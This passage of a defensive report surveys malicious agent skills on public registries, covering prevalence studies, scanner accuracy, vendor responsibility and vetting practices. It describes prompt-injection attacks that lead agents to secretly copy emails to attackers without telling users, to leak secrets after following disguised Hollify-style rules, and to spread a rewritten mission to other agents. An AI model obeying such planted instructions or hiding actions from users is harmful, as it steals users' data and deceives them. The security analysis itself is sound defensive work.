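| Wang and colleagues, *MALSKILLS* | Seven registries, March 2026 | 150,108 | Malicious | 400 | 0.27% |
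| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | Vulnerable, in a broad sense | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub, June 2026 | 61,990 | Flagged by at least one scanner | 24,148 | 39.0% |

### Why the malicious counts differ

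Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16 to 11.9 percent, mainly because of ClawHavoc, a campaign that accounts for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Without it, six malicious skills remain among 2,522, or 0.24 percent, which is close to the results of the larger studies. Koi measured ClawHub when the registry was small and one attacker had just flooded it. ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size over the next two weeks, so the malicious share fell even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled.

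The share of skills found to be malicious also varies widely between registries. Liu and colleagues' collection of 98,380 skills did not include ClawHub. Wang and colleagues covered seven registries and confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.6 percent) but only seven among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02 percent). Wang and colleagues describe the ClawHub cases as previously undisclosed, so the known ClawHavoc skills are apparently not among them. Antiy's figure of 1,184 counts what attackers uploaded and may include skills that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing it by the registry's size on any one day would be misleading.

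Duplicates also inflate some counts. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's history, but only 100 were left after they removed exact copies. Koi counted every listing, which is reasonable for estimating what a user might find in a search, but counting distinct files is better for estimating how many different attacks exist.

None of these figures gives the chance that an installed skill is malicious. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1 percent of ClawHub's skills accounted for 21 percent of downloads, while half of all skills had 515 downloads or fewer. The share of listings that are malicious therefore overstates the risk to users if those skills are mostly obscure, and understates it if attackers push them up the rankings. The large studies' counts are also minimums, because each study could confirm only the skills that its scanner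 had first flagged.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues published the most detailed of these searches in February 2026. They began by checking every skill for 14 warning signs, such as code that reads access keys or sends data to an outside address. Simple text searches work poorly on prose, so they also had GPT-5.2 look for hidden instructions and for instructions that overrode the user or steered the agent toward unsafe actions. These checks left 4,287 candidates.

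The researchers ran all the candidates in isolated containers that recorded network traffic, file access and system activity. They planted fake access keys and login keys in each container. A legitimate skill has no reason to send such a key to an unknown server, so doing so was strong evidence of theft. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. In 762 cases they saw at least one sign of trouble, such as a stolen key, a connection to an undocumented address or an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights.

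Two researchers then independently compared what each of the 762 skills did with what its documentation promised. They classified 157 as malicious, counting only skills that both judged at least probably malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with sensitive functions, such as password managers and security testing programs. The registries later removed all 157, which supports the verdicts, although a registry has little reason to defend an unknown author's skill.

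A single attacker was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1 percent. These skills imitated 85 brands in 15 industries and shared a template with 26 identical lines. In the template, the attacker assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. Excluding these skills leaves 72 malicious ones, or 0.07 percent of the collection.

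Liu and colleagues divide most of the cases between two kinds of attacker. "Data thieves", with 110 skills, have the agent download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. "Agent hijackers", with 16 skills, try to override the agent's other instructions. For example, an email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not tell the user. Eight skills combined both methods, far fewer than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that attackers follow two distinct strategies, but at least 75 of the 110 data-theft skills came from the brand imitator's template, so the pattern largely reflects one actor's habits.

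Some of the malicious skills may not come from criminals. One was a near-exact copy of a PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Zhao and colleagues describe a very similar skill whose upload server has "skillject" in its name. SkillJect is also the name of an academic project on attacking skills, so the copy may be a research demonstration. Running a skill in a sandbox doesn't reveal who wrote it or why.

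The number could also be higher than 157, since the test would have missed any skill that waits more than a minute before acting. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and concluded that 93.2 percent of them contained dormant triggers. If the same percentage of all 4,130 were malicious, the malicious share of the full collection would rise from 0.16 to about 4 percent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their review of the 605 skills that had shown signs of trouble, most of which were not malicious. Many of the "dormant triggers" may have been ordinary code that had no reason to run during the test.

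### What attackers upload

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, including deleted ones recovered from version histories. Two accounts published 569 of them, or 81 percent. Fake prerequisites appeared in 607 skills, and 609 delivered conventional malware. Another 12 skills (1.7 percent) attacked the agent rather than the computer. One included a script that rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to spread the new mission to other agents.

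The researchers started from published reports of attacks and looked for more skills by the same accounts, so large, well-known campaigns were bound to dominate their sample. But Wang and colleagues scanned whole registries and also found mostly familiar crimes, with data theft in 359 of their 400 confirmed cases. Some attackers reuse old code. Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill whose remote-access code was the same as that of a malicious PyPI package, except for the attacker's address.

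The way this malware is delivered is newer than the malware itself. Liu and colleagues found 84.2 percent of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files and only 8.5 percent in scripts.

### How well the scanners do

A scanner's recall is the share of malicious skills that it flags, its precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest skills that it flags. A scanner that flags every skill has perfect recall, but it also has poor precision and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

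Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The malicious set consisted of the 703 real attacks, 3,214 skills written by a language model, and 27 from the scanners' own test collections. They ran the generated skills in a sandbox and kept those that produced the intended behavior or that the agent recognized as an attack. The table gives eight of the results.

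| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 78.5% | 9.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 84.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 36.6% |
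| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 23.4% |

Skill Security Scan flagged benign skills more than twice as often as malicious ones, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a skill was benign. SkillScan-Security caught 84.0 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the benign ones. Of the skills it flagged, 56.6 percent were malicious, only slightly better than the 49.6 percent a scanner would get by flagging everything.

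Scanners that use a language model to read the prose and scripts together performed best. Some of these still missed many attacks written entirely in prose. AI-Infra-Guard's recall was 99.2 percent for malicious code but 74.8 percent for malicious instructions.

The reported false-alarm rates may be slightly too high. Guo and colleagues used the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as their sample of harmless skills, relying on the registry's screening instead of checking each one by hand. If a few were malicious, some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

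The ranking changes when only the 703 real attacks count. VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6 to 87.9 percent, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0 percent. VirusTotal recognizes known malware, which most of the real attacks delivered, but it caught only 9.1 percent of those that stole credentials directly. Its recall may also be higher because its partners have had time to add the ClawHavoc campaign's malware since February, when its engines missed one of the campaign's skills.

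Older security tools work poorly on skills. Guo and colleagues tried five scanners for code packages and six defenses against prompt injection. Some missed more than 80 percent of the attacks, and others flagged nearly every benign skill. One prompt-injection defense, Attention Tracker, flagged all 7,944 skills. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection defense did not help, because neither checks whether a skill's code matches the task its prose describes.

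ClawHub's three scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang found that at least one scanner had flagged 24,148 skills, but all three had flagged only 446 of them. Two annotators then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Measured against their judgments, recall ranged from 22 percent for the scanner using fixed rules to 61 percent for the one using a language model. The annotators would also have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that every scanner had passed. These rates don't show how much malware the scanners miss, because the annotators flagged any concern that deserved a human review, not only malice, and the sample came from a pool of just 276 skills that had not changed since March.

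### Why most alarms can be wrong

About half the skills in the MalSkillBench test were malicious. On a real registry, nearly all skills are harmless, so a scanner's precision is much lower even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Suppose 160 of a registry's 100,000 skills are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues found, and a scanner has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

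| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills on the registry | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 144 | 4,992 | 5,136 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 94,848 | 94,864 |

Only 144 of the 5,136 alarms (2.8 percent) are correct. Someone who investigated every alarm would look at about 35 benign skills for each malicious one. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the scanner could flag only about 0.14 percent of benign skills, or roughly one in 700.

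Similarly, Cisco's scanner rated 10.7 percent of the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection as critical. They calculate that even if it had caught every confirmed case, its precision was at most 1.1 percent. The scanner may have found some real attacks that they missed, but not enough to raise that figure much.

MalSkills, the detector built by Wang and colleagues, did much better. It lists a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or sending data, and traces how information moves between them across the prose, scripts and configuration files. It then uses a language model to check whether the connected steps amount to an attack. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, for a precision of 95 percent.

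The researchers then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65 percent. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15 percent of the non-malicious skills. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have produced about 7,500. One possible reason for the lower rate is that the test set used popular skills, which may do more complicated things than the average listing. Precision varied by registry, from 230 of 252 flagged skills on ClawHub to 25 of 97 on Skills Directory.

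Nobody reviewed the roughly 149,500 skills that MalSkills passed, so its recall on the registries is unknown. The registries had not yet confirmed the 400 cases when the paper came out. If the verdicts are right, 262 of the cases were on three registries that already ran or claimed to run security checks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the detection program that Liu and colleagues had released. It found nine of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged ten of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues had reported a precision of 99.6 percent, but their test left out most of the difficult cases. They took the malicious skills from those that the same process had already confirmed, and the harmless ones from those that matched none of its warning signs.

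### Why honest skills look malicious

Many useful skills do the same things as malicious ones. Xiong and Zhang found signs of running commands in 58 percent of the readable skills on ClawHub and signs of network access in 57 percent. For example, a skill that publishes a website has to read an access key and send it to the hosting company. A scanner can detect the key being sent, but judging whether this is theft requires checking whether the address belongs to the hosting company and whether the user asked to publish a site.

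Some false alarms are cruder. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner treated any call to a function named "compile" as possible code injection, although Python programs use a function of that name for ordinary text searches. The scanner also flagged fake passwords in test files as leaked credentials, and a standard command for clearing temporary files as a destructive action.

Other cases are hard even for people to judge. Wang and colleagues attribute many of their 220 false alarms to skills that download an installer and run it immediately. Malware does this, but so do the official instructions for many legitimate programs. The difference is in the downloaded file, which is not part of the skill.

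Context helps scanners avoid flagging honest skills. In an experiment, MalSkills flagged five of 100 honest skills when a language model made the final judgment, and 49 when it relied on fixed patterns alone. But a scanner that accepts innocent explanations can also accept false ones. For example, the copied PowerPoint skill presents its upload as a "backup" step, which sounds reasonable unless someone notices that the user never asked for an online backup.

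### Recent detectors

Two detectors from the fall of 2026 are designed to connect a skill's prose with its behavior. One, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a language model to translate the instructions into a simple program and joins that program to the skill's scripts. Fixed rules can then trace a password from the written request for it to the line of code that sends it away. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, the method averaged 95.2 percent recall and 80.2 percent precision across five language models, which implies that it flagged about 24 percent of the benign skills. The researchers therefore needed further tests and manual checks to confirm their 627 cases on ClawHub.

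*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also uses evidence from a trial run. An agent works through the skill in a sandbox, skipping any harmful step and recording the actions the skill called for. A language model then judges the skill using this record, the skill's text and the results of a rule-based scan. The system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged five of 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught the same number but flagged 40 of the benign skills.

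The trial run improved detection the most. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 when the model saw only the skill's text, 0.85 with the trial run added, and 0.89 with the rule-based scan as well. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less clear, because the researchers ran it with a small model, Qwen3:8B, and did not separate the effect of the model from that of the scanner's design.

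The detector raised false alarms on 5 of the 60 benign skills, a large improvement on 40 but still a rate of 8.3 percent. On the imaginary registry with 160 malicious skills, it would catch 136 of them and raise about 8,300 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. The true false-alarm rate could be considerably lower or higher, because the test included only 60 benign skills.

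Results also vary greatly between tests. Using only fixed rules, Cisco's scanner caught 35.6 percent of malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' test, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6 percent. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, it caught 91 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 55 percent. The two groups used different skills, and Truong-Le and colleagues chose how many warnings should count as an alarm.

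Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, merged 13 public collections of skills. They reduced 8,414 malicious records to 7,539 distinct skills, and found 34 skills that were labelled malicious in some collections and benign in others. They then trained simple programs to classify skills by their text. The best program had an F1 score, averaged over malicious and benign skills, of 0.93 when the training and test skills came from the same collections, but 0.67 when the test skills came from collections it had not seen. In the second test, it still caught 95.6 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4 percent of the benign ones, so it had partly learned to classify unfamiliar skills as malicious. A detector's score on its creators' own data may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform on a registry.

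Few of the attacks in these tests were designed to get past a particular scanner, as a determined attacker's would be. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past the scanners it tried.

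## Who should vet shared instruction files, and how?

Pillar reported its Rules File Backdoor to Cursor on February 26, 2025. According to Karliner, Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was its users' responsibility, and kept to that answer after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub received the report on March 12 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

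Pillar had found that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where people approve pull requests, so even a careful reviewer could not have seen the malicious text. On May 1, GitHub began to display a warning when a file contains hidden Unicode text, but users still have to review the file themselves.

Forever Security took the makers' side over the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. It compares an agent that follows such a file to a browser that displays a phishing page, since both are working as designed. But the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because the major browsers still check addresses against lists of known phishing sites and warn the user.

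Anthropic has defended a similar position in a dispute over Hookify, a plugin from its official Claude Code marketplace. Hookify reads rule files from the project folder and passes their text to the model through a channel the model treats as trusted. Pluto Security, a firm that publishes risk ratings for agent extensions, tested five malicious rules worded as ordinary project conventions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed all five, leaked environment variables and local secrets, and flagged none of the rules as an attack. With only five attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about half. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed. It explained that the user had accepted a dialog about trusting the folder, after which Claude Code intentionally loads the project's instruction files, hooks and plugin settings.

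Anthropic does accept responsibility for what happens before the user answers that dialog. Li and colleagues describe two flaws that let a malicious project act before then, one by running commands and the other by sending the user's login tokens to an attacker. Anthropic fixed both. The dispute is about how much a user agrees to by accepting the dialog.

### What a trust prompt covers

According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows the dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted before. It saves the answer for the folder, not for particular versions of the files in it. Trusting a Downloads folder once therefore also covers an AGENTS.md file that a web page puts there a month later.

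Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, as it often does in automated jobs. A skill can also approve tools in advance through the `allowed-tools` field in its header, and Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that these approvals apply even in a folder the user has never trusted. Soldani compared the program's behavior with Anthropic's documentation on November 12, 2026.

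Other makers also leave much of the vetting to users. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar prompt, off by default, in Google's now discontinued agent. Snowflake, a data company with its own desktop agent, tells users to vet plugins and skills before trusting them and to pin their sources to specific commits whenever they can.

According to Anthropic's security page, users are responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. But Soldani reports that interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user's or organization's settings specify another mode. In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place, so users approve much less themselves.

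### Who is in a position to act

The best argument for leaving vetting to users is that they know what they want done. A skill that sends a file to an outside server may be doing its job or stealing data, and a registry can't always tell which. But users often lack the information they need to judge. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, points out that the plugin marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox, so users have to decide for themselves what to trust. Many people also approve requests without reading them closely.

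A registry can see every upload and the account behind it. ClawHub could have noticed one account publishing 354 skills in three days, which someone looking at a single listing could not. A registry can also remove a listing for everyone at once, but installed copies remain because the format has no way to revoke them. Li and colleagues warn registries against presenting scanned skills as vetted, since a scan alone isn't enough to vet a skill.

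Agent makers can protect even people who never read a warning. Li and colleagues recommend that makers tie a user's trust in a skill to its exact contents, enforce its declared permissions and run its scripts in isolation. Makers can reasonably object that more prompts make users approve requests more carelessly, as happened with early Android permissions, and that strict isolation would break skills that need broad access to files. Checks the agent can make silently, such as comparing an installed file with the reviewed version, cause neither problem.

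An employer can decide which sources its staff may use and which passwords an agent can reach. Anthropic offers managed settings to enforce these decisions. These controls don't protect hobbyists or the many open-source contributors who work on their own machines.

Users can reasonably be expected to judge whether a skill's actions suit the task. It is harder to justify making them responsible for things they can't see, such as hidden characters or a file that changed after they approved it. Registries and agent makers can detect those more easily, and can do it for all users.

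### Standards in draft

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical in its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). It ranks excessive permissions, misleading metadata, unsafe loading of data and weak isolation next. It places uncontrolled updates, poor scanning, lack of oversight within organizations, and the loss of security information when people move a skill between agents below these.

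OWASP's guidance also divides up the duties. Publishers should sign their skills and request as few permissions as possible. Platform operators should verify publishers, scan skills and remove malicious ones quickly. Users should choose trusted publishers and regularly review what they have installed. The guidance is an early version (0.5), and people can't yet follow all of it. For example, it recommends refusing unsigned skills, but skills are usually unsigned.

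The Agent Skills specification, which the Agentic AI Foundation now maintains, imposes no security requirements on agents. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found four open proposals in the specification's public repository for new header fields that would declare a skill's capabilities, required permissions, and access to credentials and environment variables. Li and colleagues argue that new fields would not be enough, because agents already differ in how they treat the existing ones. They call for rules on what an agent must do with each field, and tests to check that it does.

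Governments are at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST and its AI center issued a request for information, which gathers comments but sets no rules. OWASP cites it as an acknowledgment that the security of agents in companies is an unsolved problem. The Open Source Security Foundation's advisory on the hackerbot-claw attacks was more practical, but it concerned weak settings in automated jobs.

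### Reading every file and linked page

Destefanis recommends treating a skill as a software dependency. Before using one, a person should read the SKILL.md, the scripts, the reference documents and any linked pages, and compare them with the skill's stated purpose. Soldani's checklist adds checks for package installations, access to credentials and any instruction that discourages review. It also covers the skill's description, because an overly broad one can cause the skill to load for tasks the reviewer never considered.

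Reading a Claude Code skill is especially important because, as Soldani describes, the skill can include shell commands that run while it loads, and its own header can approve them in advance. Unless another rule or setting blocks these commands, they run before the model has read the skill, so the model can't refuse them.

Reading the files would have exposed most ClawHavoc skills, because their fake prerequisite was visible. It would not have been enough against AIR's landing-page skill, because the linked page changed later. Li and colleagues cite another AIR study, which found that 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about one in eight, took instructions from at least one outside source that could change. Reading also fails on compiled files, which can differ from the readable code beside them, but a reviewer can reject any skill that contains a file they can't read.

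### Named reviewers for changes

Karliner recommends giving instruction files the same scrutiny as executable code, and OWASP says the same of hooks and settings files. On GitHub, a project can name the people who must approve changes to particular files. It lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS, which might contain these lines:

```
AGENTS.md         @example-org/agent-reviewers
CLAUDE.md         @example-org/agent-reviewers
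SKILL.md          @example-org/agent-reviewers
/.claude/         @example-org/agent-reviewers
/.cursor/rules/   @example-org/agent-reviewers
/.github/         @example-org/agent-reviewers
```

The last line prevents someone from quietly changing the list itself, if the project keeps it there. The project also has to turn on the setting that requires these approvals. A maintainer then could not merge a pull request like TrapDoor's as a routine documentation change, but the named reviewer would still have to recognize the attack.

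This check does not help if an automated job loads the file before anyone approves it, as happened in the attack on ambient-code/platform. It also covers only files in the repository. Soldani notes that Claude Code uses a personal skill over a project skill of the same name, so a malicious skill in a developer's home folder can silently replace the one that colleagues reviewed.

### Pinning a version and reviewing updates

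Someone who pins a skill to a hash of its contents gets either the exact version that a person reviewed or an error, because changing even one character changes the hash. Pinning would have protected anyone who reviewed the copied Paperclip skills before they became malicious.

Soldani advises pinning to a commit or a hash of the contents, because a version number is only a label that the author controls. Anthropic's community marketplace pins nearly every plugin to a commit, and Claude Code installs only that commit. Plugin4Shell bypassed this safeguard until Anthropic fixed the flaw. However, automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, so a plugin from one of them can change in the background after the user has reviewed it.

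OWASP wants companies to have a person approve each update. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this would be tiresome and suggest asking for approval again only when a change is significant enough. The agent would have to judge significance by what the change does, not by its length, because three added lines were enough to make the copied PowerPoint skill in Liu and colleagues' study start uploading users' files.

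Pinning a skill's files doesn't cover anything the skill fetches from elsewhere, such as the web page in AIR's experiment. Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a skill's script used a Python package without specifying a version. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version of the package, the script downloads it, even though the skill itself hasn't changed.

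Authors can prevent this by pinning the packages too, but few do. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings on SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Of the 2,871 that declared a dependency, 99 percent left at least one unpinned. However, a pinned skill or package doesn't receive security fixes until somebody reviews and installs the new version.

### Declared permissions

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field removes the permission prompts for the tools it lists and leaves every other tool available. A skill that lists only file reading can still ask to run a command. The field looks similar to phone app permissions, but a phone blocks an app from using the camera or reading contacts unless the user allows it.

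Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers declared any tools. When they compared those declarations with what a language model judged each skill capable of doing, 59 percent left out at least one capability, most often running commands or using the network. Skill authors on ClawHub declared tools more often than those on SkillsMP, but 88 percent of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31 percent on SkillsMP. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers' company built the scanner and nobody outside the company has evaluated the results.

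Incomplete declarations mislead reviewers, but overly broad ones are more directly dangerous because they remove permission prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Of the 770 skills, 304 declared at least one type of access that the researchers found no use for in the skill.

OWASP proposes a stricter format in which the author lists the exact files a skill may read or change and the internet addresses it may contact. If agents enforced these limits, a calculator skill could not send passwords to an undeclared server. But the author still writes the list, so AIR could have declared its fake Stitch address, and a reviewer who didn't know who owned that address might have approved it. The example in OWASP's proposal also lets authors put a skill's risk level and scan result in its header, where they are worth little unless someone else confirms them.

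Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries determine for themselves what a skill can do and show users the evidence. Reviewers could then start with skills that combine risky capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network, few enough for people to check by hand.

### Signatures and curated collections

A digital signature lets an agent check that a skill came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. This check could have exposed the altered Claude Code extension if Cursor had compared each copy against Anthropic's signature. Li and colleagues also want registries to tie publishers' names to verified identities, which would make impersonation harder. But a signed skill can still be malicious, because an attacker can sign malware under their own name or steal a trusted publisher's account and key.

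A company can instead keep its own collection of reviewed skills. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar sites for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that organizations build collections from trustworthy sources and control who can add or update skills. Trail of Bits offers its own collection, but organizations can follow the advice without using it.

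If agents can install skills only from the company's collection, inflated download counts and lookalike names on public sites no longer matter. Requesting an invented name returns an error instead of a stranger's skill. The protection still depends on how well reviewers check each skill, and AIR's skill entered a well-known repository through ordinary review. The company also has to stop people from bypassing the collection. OWASP cites the security firm Bitdefender, which found employees installing OpenClaw on work computers with a single command and no security review.

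### Sandboxes and limited credentials

A sandbox limits what a poisoned skill can do if it gets past the other checks, by restricting which files and internet addresses the agent's commands can reach. If the agent also runs without the keys to the company's cloud accounts, a malicious skill can't steal them. When a task needs a key, OWASP recommends using one that gives the agent only the access it requires, and replacing it regularly.

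Soldani explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers the model's own commands but not a plugin's hooks or background programs, which run with the user's full permissions. Plugins can also contain "mods", code that runs inside Claude Code. On a personal computer without company settings or a company login, a mod can approve a command that the user's own rules forbid. To contain a plugin, a user has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

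Data can also leave through a permitted address. Pluto Security cites a January 2026 demonstration against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Hidden text in a Word document made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service, which the network rules allowed. Unit 42 recommends monitoring which addresses a skill contacts after installation and comparing them with its documentation. This check would not have caught the Cowork attack, and it usually reveals a theft only after it has started.

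### What registries screen, and how npm and PyPI compare

| Registry | Automated screening | Conditions for a listing |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | VirusTotal, ClawScan and, since June 2026, an NVIDIA scanner | A GitHub account at least a week old; approved file types only, with no compiled programs or archives |
| skills.sh | Scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk | A skill in a Git repository |
| SkillsMP | A scan at installation, according to the site's documentation | A skill in a public GitHub repository |

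Trail of Bits explains that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill against an unchanging scanner until the skill passes. ClawHub bans compiled files whether or not they seem malicious, so that kind of adjustment won't defeat the ban.

Nobody has shown how much the screening reduces attacks. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malicious intent in 6.6 percent of the SkillsMP listings and 3.6 percent of the ClawHub listings. They caution against attributing the difference to either site's policy, since they sampled the sites differently and ClawHub's rate had been 6.3 percent before they added more listings to their sample.

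The older package registries introduced protections slowly. npm decided to stop running installation scripts by default about ten years after Tschacher's experiment and seven weeks after the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. The change closed one route, but the worm's next version used agent and editor settings instead.

Both registries also strengthened their logins. npm began requiring two-factor logins from the maintainers of its most-used packages in 2022, and PyPI has required them from all users since the start of 2024. Two-factor login protects an account if its password is stolen, but it did not stop the chalk and debug attack, which used a fake login page.

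ClawHub moved faster, announcing its VirusTotal partnership six days after Koi's report. But OWASP notes that skill registries still largely lack the tools that npm and PyPI have for tracing where a package came from. Skill registries also appear to have fewer outside researchers watching new uploads, which may be why the copied Paperclip skills stayed up much longer than the same attacker's PyPI packages.

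### A skill taken through the checks

Suppose a developer at a small company finds a skill that drafts release notes, the summary of changes that accompanies a new version of a program. The folder contains a Python script and this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from merged pull requests.
allowed-tools: Bash, Read
---
Follow the current style guide at docs.example.com/notes.
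Run scripts/collect.py to list the merged pull requests.
```

The script reads a GitHub access key, downloads the list of pull requests and uses one outside package without specifying a version. A colleague reviews the skill in five steps:

1. **Find the source.** The reviewer locates the original repository, confirms that it is older than the copies and records the current commit.
2. **Read everything.** The reviewer opens each file as raw text in an editor that marks invisible characters, and also reads the style guide. Nothing looks malicious, but the guide could change, the package has no pin, and the header approves shell commands in advance.
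3. **Remove the weak points.** The reviewer saves the style guide in the skill's folder, deletes the link, pins the package to a hash and takes `Bash` out of the header.
4. **Try it out.** The reviewer runs the skill on a disposable virtual machine with a key that can only read one test repository. The skill contacts GitHub and no other address.
5. **Decide.** The reviewer accepts the edited version and adds it to the company's collection, with its hash, the reviewer's name, the date and instructions for removing it. Any update goes through the same steps.

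The original skill was harmless. A poisoned version could fail at different points:

| Poisoned version | What would stop it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A visible setup step installs malware | Reading the file | A scan, if the malware is on another site |
| Invisible characters hide an instruction | An editor that marks them | Reading the formatted page |
| The style guide's owner adds a malicious instruction next month | Using a saved copy of the guide | Reading the guide today, a hash of the skill, the trial run |
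| Someone releases a malicious version of the package | Pinning the package | A hash of the skill's own files |
| An attacker takes over the author's account and updates the skill | Pinning the skill | A signature, if the attacker also has the key |
| The script steals the access key, but only after a certain date | Reading the script closely | The trial run |
| The skill adds a link to a fake download page to the notes | Reading the skill, or checking the notes before publication | The sandbox and the limited key, since writing notes is the skill's job |

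If the reviewer missed the delayed theft, the attacker would get a key that can only read certain repositories, provided the company issues the same kind of limited key for everyday use. That could still expose private code, but the attacker could not change it or get into the company's cloud accounts.

Reviewing a skill this short may take longer than writing a new one. Soldani suggests writing a small local skill when someone needs only one procedure from a large plugin, and the same reasoning applies here. The company could keep the idea, write its own instructions and use a script that its developers already understand.
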